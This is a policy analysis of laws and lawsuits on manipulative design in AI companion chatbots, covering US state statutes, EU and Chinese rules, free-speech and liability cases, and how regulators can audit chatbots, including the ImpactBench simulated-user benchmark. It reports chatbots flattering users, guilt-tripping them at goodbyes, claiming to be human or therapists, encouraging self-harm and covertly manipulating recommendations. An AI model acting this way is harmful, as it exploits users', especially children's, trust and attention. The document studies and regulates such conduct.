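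Washington's law also lists techniques that companies may not use on minors, but it requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent them, so a company can defend itself by showing what it did. California's new statute is similar, and Brinsa notes that it adds risk assessments and independent audits. New York's law has no such defence, so a stray reply could violate it even if the company had taken measures that would satisfy Washington's law.

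Washington's list better targets spending and repeat use. It covers prompts to return for emotional support and requests for purchases that supposedly keep the relationship going. The item on purchases would apply if a companion told a child that upgrading would let them be closer, as Replika's chatbot allegedly told a user. But a child who lies about her age on a general service may get no protection, because the law's application there depends on what the company knows about her age.

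Colorado's law, which takes effect in 2027, prohibits companies from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. This is an ordinary design rule. An inspector could check compliance without reading any conversations, either by reading the code that awards the points or by opening a test account and recording when they arrive.

The rule is also narrow. It allows daily streaks because they reward users on a fixed schedule. A chatbot's replies are unpredictable, and an unexpectedly affectionate one may matter more to a lonely teenager than fifty points, but it may not count as a "similar reward". Colorado's rule is easier to enforce than New York's because it does not regulate the conversation itself, but for the same reason it probably does less to limit users' attachment to the chatbot.

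China's ban on inducing emotional dependence regulates the effect on users. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator published a draft of the measures that proposed product requirements to prevent such dependence. The draft barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required them to show a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

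The draft also covered typed goodbyes, which a rule on exit buttons would miss. If a user asked to leave a companion service by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the provider had to stop the service promptly. Under that wording, the fifteen-year-old could type "exit" and the chatbot would have no chance to reply with a message about loneliness or an amazing story. A keyword list is crude and might not include "I'm going to bed," but a company can test it in advance, and no one has to argue over which farewells are manipulative.

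The draft's approach to age differed from New York's. It required providers to recognise users who seemed to be minors, switch them to a special mode and give them a way to appeal. Most adults would never face an age check under such a system, but the software would have to infer everyone's age from what they say and do, which would mean monitoring the conversations of adults as well as children.

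### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It protects adults as well as children, and it covers companion apps and general assistants alike. A regulator must establish four things to prove a breach:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
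3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban uses the word "purposefully", but under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, it may still apply if a model learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human ratings without anyone at the company intending this.

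The Act's requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle. A guilt-laden goodbye from a companion app may well be manipulative and change what users do, but even half an hour of lost sleep is hardly significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, harm may accumulate over time, so a regulator could rely on the effects of months of lost sleep. It would then need evidence that the design, rather than the user's existing loneliness, was likely to cause the harm, which current studies of companion use can't easily provide.

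The Commission's guidelines describe a companion app that uses emotional cues to create attachment and addiction-like behaviour, with suicide as a possible result. Article 5(1)(a) can therefore be used against the most harmful products, but it is much less useful against ordinary pressure that wastes a little of each person's time, even if it affects millions.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

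The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026 (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations. A regulation applies directly in every member state, which the Commission needs in order to investigate companies itself. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions.

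Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would cover every business with an online interface, including apps that offer only private companion chats.

Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 10 does not require significant harm, so it could work much better against everyday pressure. A chatbot company could still argue that a sentence written by its model is not part of the "interface", or that staying for another half hour on a free app is not economic behaviour. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the existing directive weakens the second argument, because it counts continuing to use a service as a decision that consumer law protects.

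The proposal also contains a blacklist of deceptive designs that would count as unfair in all circumstances. The Commission could add patterns to the list without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that affect much of the EU. With a blacklist, the regulator does not have to prove an effect on users in each case. Blacklists work best for patterns that an inspector can recognise on sight, such as a hidden reject button, but a chatbot pressing users to stay when they say goodbye would be harder to define.

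The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes several narrower provisions that would affect companion apps:

- **Virtual currency.** An app that sells coins or gems would have to show what an item costs in real money. If the app is aimed at minors or known to have them as users, purchases with virtual currency would be off by default for minors, and only a parent could approve them.
- **Advertising.** A business could not use profiling to target adverts at someone it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, or base targeted adverts on sensitive data such as health. The Commission considered a general ban on adverts that exploit vulnerability but did not include one in this article. A companion app might therefore still be able to target an adult because she seemed lonely, provided it did not use health data.
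- **Vulnerable adults.** The test for vulnerability would include a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. That could help a bereaved user, though ordinary loneliness may not qualify.

The advertising rule does not require businesses to collect extra data to find out who is a minor. The proposal leaves age checks to the KIDS Act, a separate law on children's online safety that the Commission presented in September 2026. The Digital Fairness Act's protection for children will therefore depend partly on what the KIDS Act requires companies to find out about users' ages. If companies can remain uncertain, they can avoid some of these duties. New York closed that gap by making an age check a condition of offering the features.

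### Bans, off-by-default rules and off switches

In early 2025 a Commission official said that letting users turn off addictive features was "a real possibility", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. The Commission was also considering turning such features off by default and banning particularly harmful ones aimed at children. These three options produce very different results.

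The table again assumes that 10% of users opt out of a feature that is on by default and 15% opt in to one that is off by default.

| Type of rule | Users who end up with the feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | 90% | A setting that lets users disable streaks |
| Off by default | 15% | Virtual currency for minors under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, with a parent's approval |
| Ban | Only those who evade it | Unpredictable rewards for minors in Colorado |

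An off switch changes little unless people dislike the feature enough to look for it. It suits features that bother some users and help others, such as follow-up questions. It is poorly suited to compulsive use because the user has to resist the habit, usually while the app is encouraging it. Even a user who turns off streaks on a good day may turn them back on later.

A rule that a feature must be off by default is harder for a company to get around if a parent must approve turning it on. That safeguard works best when the parent understands the feature, but few parents could explain what a chatbot's memory does.

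Bans are the hardest rules to get around, but they also take the feature away from people who benefit from it. That loss is small for unpredictable rewards, since a child gives up little if her points arrive on schedule, but it is much larger for memory. Under New York's ban, a parent cannot allow a chatbot to remember that a child is autistic and finds metaphors confusing, unless the parent can supply the information separately. Virginia's commission proposed a default that a parent could change, which seems a better fit for a feature with obvious uses.

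A law can also combine these types. S9051B bans its twelve features for children and turns them off by default for adults. That makes sense for emotional appeals but less sense for promoting suicide, because S9051B would no longer prohibit that feature for an adult who proves her age, though she would presumably not want it either.

### Too broad or too weak

Technology companies mostly object that these laws cover too much. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has called S9051B deeply flawed. According to Brinsa, the group warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring, homework and coding tools, and says the vague wording raises constitutional concerns.

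The law exempts tools for research, technical assistance or greater efficiency only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. A homework helper built on a general model could fail that test whenever a student got it to discuss football. It would then have to follow the whole list, including the rule against implying a professional relationship, so it could not call itself the student's tutor. Lawmakers could fix this by exempting tools that companies have taken reasonable steps to keep on topic.

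The vagueness is harder to fix. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa cites the Forum's example of a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be flattery, a claim to feel emotion, or the encouragement a frightened child needs before talking to an adult.

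Supporters can reply that a precise list is easy to evade, since companies would replace any banned phrases with others. The attorney general can also issue regulations that clarify the general terms. More than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group. Their support shows that the concern is widespread, but not that each of the twelve features harms children.

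The evidence for these restrictions is uneven. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support a limit on sycophancy more than a ban on sounding human. The case for the memory limit is weaker still, since users report both welcome and unwelcome reminders. A legislature that wanted a shorter list of banned features could keep the ban on emotional pressure at farewells, add one on curiosity hooks, and set a test for sycophancy instead of prohibiting every compliment.

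The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the European Commission that no new law is necessary because existing law already addresses these harms. The paper finds this argument superficially plausible, since the Digital Services Act prohibits manipulative interfaces. But a companion app that pressures adults to stay a little longer could escape both that Act, because of its exclusions, and the AI Act's ban, because of its harm requirement.

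Other critics want lawmakers to rely less on users to protect themselves. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement, and that companies' greater power and information make the problem worse. Their policy brief, published by the DSA Observatory (2026), calls for a blacklist of unacceptable practices, including addictive ones. On their account, an off switch would leave users to resist these designs while companies kept their incentive to use them.

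That argument is strong for features whose main purpose is to prolong use, but weaker for companionship itself. Some adults want a chatbot that remembers them and sounds affectionate, and there is some evidence that it relieves their loneliness. A default they can freely change is easier to justify for them than a ban. Lawmakers could still prohibit the company from using the chatbot to influence that choice. They could also ban appeals to guilt, curiosity hooks and unpredictable rewards for everyone, because adults who want a companion would lose little without them.

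## Free speech, platform immunity and product liability

In the United States, a company can challenge any of these laws in court, and a bereaved parent can sue the company even if no such law has passed. Both kinds of case often depend on whether the disputed feature counts as product design or speech. Lawmakers and plaintiffs prefer to call it design because American law strongly protects speech and the online services that carry it.

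### Why the label matters

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Companies can also use it as a defence against private lawsuits, because a court that orders them to pay damages is exercising government power.

Judges first ask whether a rule is *content-based*, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message, as a ban on chatbots discussing diets with teenagers would. A content-based rule faces *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. Few rules pass. A rule that burdens speech regardless of its content, such as a midnight closing time for all chats, faces *intermediate scrutiny*. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A rule that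 affects no expression, such as a duty to give refunds, faces neither test.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. If someone lies about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Facebook. The immunity applies only when a lawsuit treats the company as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

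A chatbot's own words do not easily meet this condition. When a companion chatbot tells a teenager that it gets lonely without her, the company's model generated the sentence, and the statute treats anyone partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it. A company has a better claim to immunity when its chatbot quotes a web page, and perhaps when a user wrote the character's description. But Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a judge to dismiss the best-known chatbot case.

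Plaintiffs have another reason to focus on design. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, often without proof that the manufacturer was careless, but courts have generally refused to apply it to words and ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled against two people who fell seriously ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom resembles the book because it conveys information, and the charts because people use it as a tool.

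### The speed filter in Lemmon v. Snap

The design theory's first big success was a case about Snapchat, a photo-sharing app. In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour. Minutes earlier, one of them had opened Snapchat's "speed filter", which showed the phone's speed on a photo. Snapchat also awarded trophies and streaks without telling users how to earn them, and many users suspected that it rewarded photos taken at 100 miles an hour or more. Two of the families sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design.

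A trial judge dismissed *Lemmon v. Snap* under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2021. Judge Wardlaw reasoned that Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without changing anything its users posted. Snap had also built the filter and the reward system itself, so the claim did not depend on anyone else's information.

Under the ruling, the families could not have blamed Snap for showing the young men other people's speeding pictures. EFF, the digital rights group, stresses that such claims succeed only if they do not blame a company for what users make with its tools. The court decided only that the case could continue, and it addressed Section 230, not the First Amendment.

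In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (2021), the law professor Eric Goldman criticises the decision, arguing that the filter produces content for users to publish. It does, but the families complained about the driving, which would have been just as dangerous if nobody had posted the picture. A complaint about a guilt-laden goodbye is different because it depends entirely on the words.

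### California's design laws

Two California laws on children's online services have tested how far a legislature can go in regulating design. The Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022 covers businesses whose services children are likely to use. The Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 restricts personalised feeds and sets defaults that a parent can change. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged both laws, and the Ninth Circuit has ruled on them one provision at a time.

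| Provision | What the Ninth Circuit did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risk that children see harmful material (Design Code) | Kept it blocked in 2024 | Companies would have to judge content |
| Hide the number of likes by default (Addiction Act) | Ordered the lower court to block it in 2025 | It forbids a particular message |
| Make accounts private by default (Addiction Act) | Refused to block it in 2025 | It treats every message alike |
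| Limits on dark patterns and on using children's data (Design Code) | Kept them blocked in 2026 | Key terms are too vague |
| Estimate users' ages or give everyone children's privacy protections (Design Code) | Lifted the block in 2026 and returned the question to the lower court | NetChoice had not shown that it restricts speech in most cases |

The most useful comparison for chatbots is between California's two default settings for minors, one hiding like counts and the other making accounts private. Both looked like design, and a parent could switch off either one. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) wrote that the first setting let a platform show a minor a post but not tell her how many likes it had, so the rule depended on what the platform wanted to communicate. That setting failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The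 private-account default passed intermediate scrutiny because a minor's friends could still send her any message. If a like count is a message, so is a chatbot's "I missed you," unless a court decides that a chatbot's words are not speech.

The Design Code's dark-pattern rule failed instead because of how it was drafted. It barred companies from using dark patterns to lead children into actions that the companies had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. In the March 2026 ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith objected that this could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings, and that a company with millions of young users might break the law because of one child's reaction. The lower court had thought NetChoice unlikely to win its First Amendment challenge to this rule. Colorado's ban on unpredictable rewards avoids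 this drafting problem by naming the feature it prohibits.

Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that other states' design codes use the same vague terms. Arkansas may have a similar problem. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) reports a challenge to the state's ban on design features that could "cause" a user to commit suicide, develop an eating disorder or become addicted to social media. A company can't easily know in advance which features could do that.

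Each side describes the California rulings as a success. NetChoice says five of the six Design Code provisions it challenged are still blocked. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, writes that the court has largely rejected NetChoice's attempts to invalidate the two laws. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, which supported the Design Code in court. Both descriptions are fair, because NetChoice failed to strike down either law as a whole but won on several individual provisions.

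These rulings are also preliminary. NetChoice mostly brought facial challenges, which ask a court to block a rule for everyone. To win one, it had to show that the rule's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A chatbot company that challenged a rule only as applied to its own product would have less to prove.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on a companion chatbot came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also alleged that the app was badly designed because it did not confirm users' ages, had no adequate way to report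 problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. This test is generous to plaintiffs, since every conversation on an app depends on somebody having designed the app. It works for the missing age check, but less well for human mannerisms, which users mostly experience as words.

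Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of the claims because users have a right to receive its chatbots' speech. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, but she found that it had not adequately explained the similarity. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to an AI tool.

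Critics focused their attacks on this part of the ruling. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls it plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that the decision breaks with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also says the judge was wrong. The critics are probably right that courts will end up treating most chatbot output as speech, because a rule that left it unprotected would let a government ban chatbots from criticising it. But the judge left the question open rather than ruling that the output lacked protection. The parties settled in early 2026, before any appeals court could decide it.

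### The 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube

Families, school districts and states have brought thousands of claims that social media platforms addict or endanger children. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing many of these cases, ruled on the disputed features separately. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and obstacles to deleting an account. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds, and that the First Amendment barred claims about the timing of notifications that carried the platforms' own content. On that reasoning, a plaintiff could sue over a companion app's hidden exit option but might not be able to sue over when the app sends messages such as "I miss you".

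Two juries reached verdicts in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by making misleading statements and taking unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience, and it set penalties of $375 million. The case is an imperfect test of the design theory because it was partly about what Meta told the public. False commercial statements get little constitutional protection, so a state that can prove them does not need to separate design from speech. The jury left a judge to decide the state's public nuisance claim and its request for changes to Meta's platforms.

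The California verdict is a better test. A 20-year-old woman said she had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since childhood and that this had damaged her mental health. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in total. Under Section 230, jurors could not blame the companies for the posts and videos she had seen, so they had to consider the effects of the platforms' features separately. It is hard to know how well they managed this, because an endless feed does its harm by delivering posts that people want to see and would not be addictive without them.

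Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal the California one. The appeals matter more than the sums. The New Mexico penalty is less than one day of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was about $200 billion. But the California case was a test for many similar claims, and an appeals court could rule that the jury should never have heard it.

### Suits against chatbot companies

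States have also begun to use consumer protection law against chatbots. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging that the company exposed children to harm, including encouragement of self-harm, while presenting its service as safe. A state that sues over such marketing does not have to prove that a chatbot is a product. Garcia's case similarly claimed that the app misled users because its characters insisted they were real people or licensed therapists. Goldman objects that those statements were part of the fiction, not marketing.

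The parents of Adam Raine filed the leading case against OpenAI in California in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide that year after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint treats ChatGPT's memory, human-like empathy, sycophancy and efforts to prolong conversations as defects, and legislators want to regulate several of these features. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and says he misused it. By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits, according to JCOTS, which also lists a March 2026 suit blaming Google's Gemini for a man's suicide.

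The AI LEAD Act, a bill from a Democratic and a Republican senator, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Courts would then not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Developers could still raise a First Amendment defence, because Congress can't override the Constitution.

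Challenges to related laws suggest how companies would attack a companion-chatbot law. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Masnick and Gellis, who report the case for the technology site Techdirt, find the tools repellent but consider the law far too broad. In November NetChoice sued over New York's mental health warnings for social media. Foster (2026), writing for the group in *NetChoice Sues New York*, argues that the state can't force websites to deliver its message. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado.

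Those warning cases are relevant to the notices that chatbot laws require. Courts are more lenient when the government makes a business disclose a plain fact about its product than when it makes the business state a disputed opinion. A notice that the user is talking to an AI should therefore be more likely to survive a free speech challenge than a warning that the conversation may damage the user's mental health.

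Courts sometimes rule against the industry. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, upheld Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis describe the ruling as the product of a moral panic. The decision suggests that a chatbot law limited to children might fare better in some courts than in others.

### The case that design is expression

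Writing an AI companion's personality involves choices much like a novelist's. Whether the character is shy, teasing or devoted affects everything it says, and a law that forbids devotion changes the character. The Supreme Court took a similar view of video games in 2011, when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. It held that games express ideas through familiar devices such as dialogue and plot, and through features particular to the medium, such as the player's interaction with the virtual world.

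Speech also does not lose protection because it is highly effective. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The judge wrote that constitutional protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

The user's right to receive speech may be the companies' best argument, because that right does not depend on the speech having a human author. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign sender had any. That law was in effect an off-by-default rule. The precedent is a problem for Virginia's proposal to keep romantic conversation off until an adult chooses it, since that default also depends on content. Changing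 a setting is a smaller burden than asking a government office for propaganda, but the principle is similar.

Character Technologies combined these points in its motion to dismiss. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company cited many cases in which courts had dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led minors to kill themselves or others. The company also warned that the changes Garcia wanted would interfere with what users could receive. Goldman, who generally sides with the companies, admits to being uncomfortable with this argument when the listener was allegedly addicted to the speech and used it for self-harm.

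### The case that a court can judge the feature alone

The best reply is to ask, starting from *Lemmon*, whether the company could fix the problem and leave every message available. It could do so by adding an age check, a working report button or a way to close an account. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Garcia made a similar point about age checks and filters. A jury can compare the product's risks and benefits with and without the feature, as it would for a seat belt in a car, and need not decide whether anything the chatbot said was good or bad.

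Goldman calls the line between a defect and an expression illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This argument is too broad. A button that charges customers by accident is part of what a game does, but regulators described that defect without discussing the game's story. His criticism is strongest where the feature consists of words, such as an AI companion's claims to have feelings. He also argued in May 2025 that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on sexual websites, which makes that objection much weaker.

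Supporters of design rules can also appeal to the user's freedom, since a listener's right to hear an AI companion surely includes a right to stop listening. The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP, 2025) filed a brief for design researchers in the Design Code case, arguing that a ban on dark patterns preserves people's ability to make free and informed choices.

Another reply is that some outputs may not express anyone's message. Judge Nelson explained that an algorithm is more likely to count as expression if it carries out human editorial directions, and probably does not count if it merely gives users what their behaviour suggests they want. Sycophancy that a model learned from users' thumbs-up ratings looks much like the second case, while a personality that a company describes in a published document and deliberately trains looks more like editing. The law could therefore give more protection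 to a company that chose to make its chatbot flattering than to one that let user ratings make it so.

The more firmly a company claims a chatbot's words as its own message to gain free speech protection, the harder it is for the company to blame users or training data for them, and the easier it is for a plaintiff to show that the company controlled the risk. Goldman thinks this is why Character Technologies stressed its users' right to listen and avoided saying who was speaking.

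### Three rules compared

A rule requiring every chat to have a visible button that ends it with one tap should survive a legal challenge, because it applies whatever the conversation is about and removes no message. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on account deletion suggests that a plaintiff could also treat a missing exit button as a defect. The rule becomes more vulnerable if it also dictates what the exit screen may say. Banning only sad messages after the tap would single out messages by their content, which a ban on all further messages would avoid. A plaintiff would find causation harder to prove than a defect. Participants in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues stayed despite a prominent exit button, so a missing button may explain little of the harm.

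Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots' memory captures psychiatric profiles of children, which shows why parents see it as dangerous. A rule requiring all of a child's chats to be deleted after twelve hours would resemble the private-account default, because it would apply regardless of what the chats said. A precise time limit would also avoid the vagueness that defeated the Design Code's data rules.

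Companies could respond by citing a 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Vermont law against using pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. The Court treated limits on using information to speak as limits on speech. New York's rule is open to this objection because it restricts how the chatbot uses health and personal information, not whether the company stores it. Exempting allergies and other safety information would make the rule better for children but slightly weaker in court, because whether it applied would then depend on the subject of the information. A parent-controlled memory setting that is off by default avoids the problem because the family decides which benefits are worth having.

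**A ban on flattery** is the most likely of the three to fail. Under New York's version, whether a chatbot may comment on a child's essay depends on whether the comment is praise or criticism. This distinction is based on content, and a court might even see it as favouring one viewpoint. The word "flattery" is also vague, which gives companies a second ground for challenging the ban.

The state would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. It has some evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues, who tested warning banners and found that they did not reliably reduce sycophancy's influence. But a company could point to alternatives the state has not tried, such as a less flattering default. A lawsuit that treated flattery as a defect would face a similar objection, since a jury would have to decide which compliments were excessive.

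A law is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it regulates how flattery gets into the model, by requiring sycophancy tests and limiting the use of user ratings to approve updates, because these rules don't prohibit any particular reply. A required test still carries some risk, since the Ninth Circuit blocked the risk assessments in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code because they made companies give opinions on harmful content. A sycophancy test should therefore measure something narrower, such as how often a model abandons correct answers when users push back.

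## How a regulator can check chatbot design

Rules on testing and training records may survive a free speech challenge, but they achieve little unless someone can check compliance. French inspectors could prove a cookie-banner breach by counting the clicks needed to refuse cookies. Chatbot design is harder to check because a screenshot proves only that the chatbot once gave a particular reply, and the company may replace the model a week later.

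### What an inspector can examine

An inspector can look at five kinds of evidence, most of which the company holds. One is the A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups behave.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Settings screens | Anyone with an account; the company for past versions | What is on by default and how hard it is to leave |
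| Standing instructions | The company that runs the chatbot | What the company told the model to do |
| Training goals | The model's developer | Which behaviour the developer rewarded |
| A/B test records | The company that ran the test | That a design changed what users did, and that the company knew |
| Conversations | The company for real ones; anyone can create test ones | How the chatbot behaves and roughly how often |

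A chatbot's standing instructions are strong evidence if they contain something incriminating. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, researchers secretly told GPT-4o to manipulate users at set points in a conversation, for example by describing one hotel warmly and its rival in a single plain sentence. Two human coders each found manipulation in 88% of the sampled replies that were supposed to contain it. An inspector who read a single transcript might mistake the reply for an honest recommendation, but would recognize the manipulation at once after reading the instruction.

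Harmless instructions prove much less. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, reviewed 28 studies and concluded that a chatbot can manipulate people without anyone intending it, either because training rewarded engagement or because the model imitates manipulative text. An investigator may therefore find no embarrassing emails like those that hurt Amazon. Records of what the developer rewarded would be more useful, though they can't show what the model learned.

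A/B tests are the best evidence of a design's effect, because users don't choose which version they get. Beltrán (2026) writes in *Neutralising Deceptive Patterns* that regulators applying the EU's Digital Services Act need to prove only a measurable effect on users, not intent. A company's own test could prove that effect. But a duty to hand over test results might lead companies to run fewer tests, or to avoid measuring anything that looks like harm. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring tests of certain changes, such as a new way for a chatbot to respond when a user says goodbye.

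### Keeping every version

The FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) against Amazon offers a model for record-keeping. Amazon must save a digital copy of every screen in Prime's US sign-up and cancellation processes, on every platform and device, including anything that appears when a user follows a link or hovers the pointer over something. Amazon must create these records for five years and keep each one for five years. The FTC can demand documents at 14 days' notice, and its staff may pose as customers without warning.

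A saved screen preserves nearly everything that an Amazon customer saw. The same copy of a chatbot would show an empty text box and a few menus. To preserve the chatbot's behaviour, a company would have to keep the following for each version:

- a working copy of the model, including the settings that control how much its replies vary
- the standing instructions, including any used in experiments
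- the default settings, memory rules and filters
- a record of what training rewarded and what the company told its human raters
- the test results, the release dates and the share of users who got that version.

An inspector could then run last spring's version of the chatbot, send it the same goodbye several hundred times and count the replies that pressure the user to stay. The new replies would not match the originals word for word, but the inspector could estimate how common such replies had been.

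This would still miss behaviour that depends on a long relationship, because a new test account doesn't have a year of stored memories. Keeping everyone's conversations would capture this behaviour but greatly reduce privacy. In a survey cited by *AI Watchdog*, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A better compromise would be to keep every version of the product but only a small random sample of chats, with identifying details removed, and to let users who complain submit their own chats.

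California's new law requires companies to document risk assessments for companion chatbots open to children, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. An assessment is the company's own opinion of its product, which the state could check if it had a working copy of the chatbot.

### Testing with simulated users

Hiring people to hold thousands of conversations is slow, so researchers increasingly have one AI model play the user while they test another. The largest recent example comes from Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Their method has five steps:

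1. Researchers define a behaviour that a judge can recognise in a transcript, such as discouraging the user from seeing friends.
2. An AI model writes three scenarios that might provoke it, each with a teenage and an adult version.
3. A second model plays the user for up to six exchanges. At set points it applies pressure, for instance by rejecting the chatbot's first answer.
4. A third model reads the whole transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred.
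5. The researchers calculate how often each chatbot passed.

Researchers tested ten models on 809 behaviours in 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of the tests for that behaviour. On harmful behaviours that affect social relationships, the best model passed 83.3% of tests and the worst 17.3%. This gap suggests that developers can prevent much of this behaviour.

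Reading whole transcripts matters because a chatbot can lapse partway through a conversation. One simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, whether to move for a new job. The model first helped the user weigh the options, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it replied "Turn down this offer." It later returned to a balanced discussion, so a judge who saw only the last message would have missed the lapse.

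Reviewers found that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also tested models through the developer interface (API), which excluded special modes for children or learners that exist only in the apps. Six exchanges are too few to show dependence building up, and the benchmark measures the chatbot's behavior but not its effects on people.

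Simulated users may also be poor stand-ins for people. Reviewers rated 81% of a sample of the simulated users as somewhat or very realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a stricter check, which replaces the simulated user with real people and keeps the task and the AI system the same to isolate the effect of the simulation. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a small model trained to imitate users scored 75.1 on conversational simulation, while the best of the other models tested, which included leading commercial ones, scored 61.7. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that the most capable model makes the most lifelike user. A model that imitates the average user well may also fail to reproduce how a lonely fifteen-year-old would behave.

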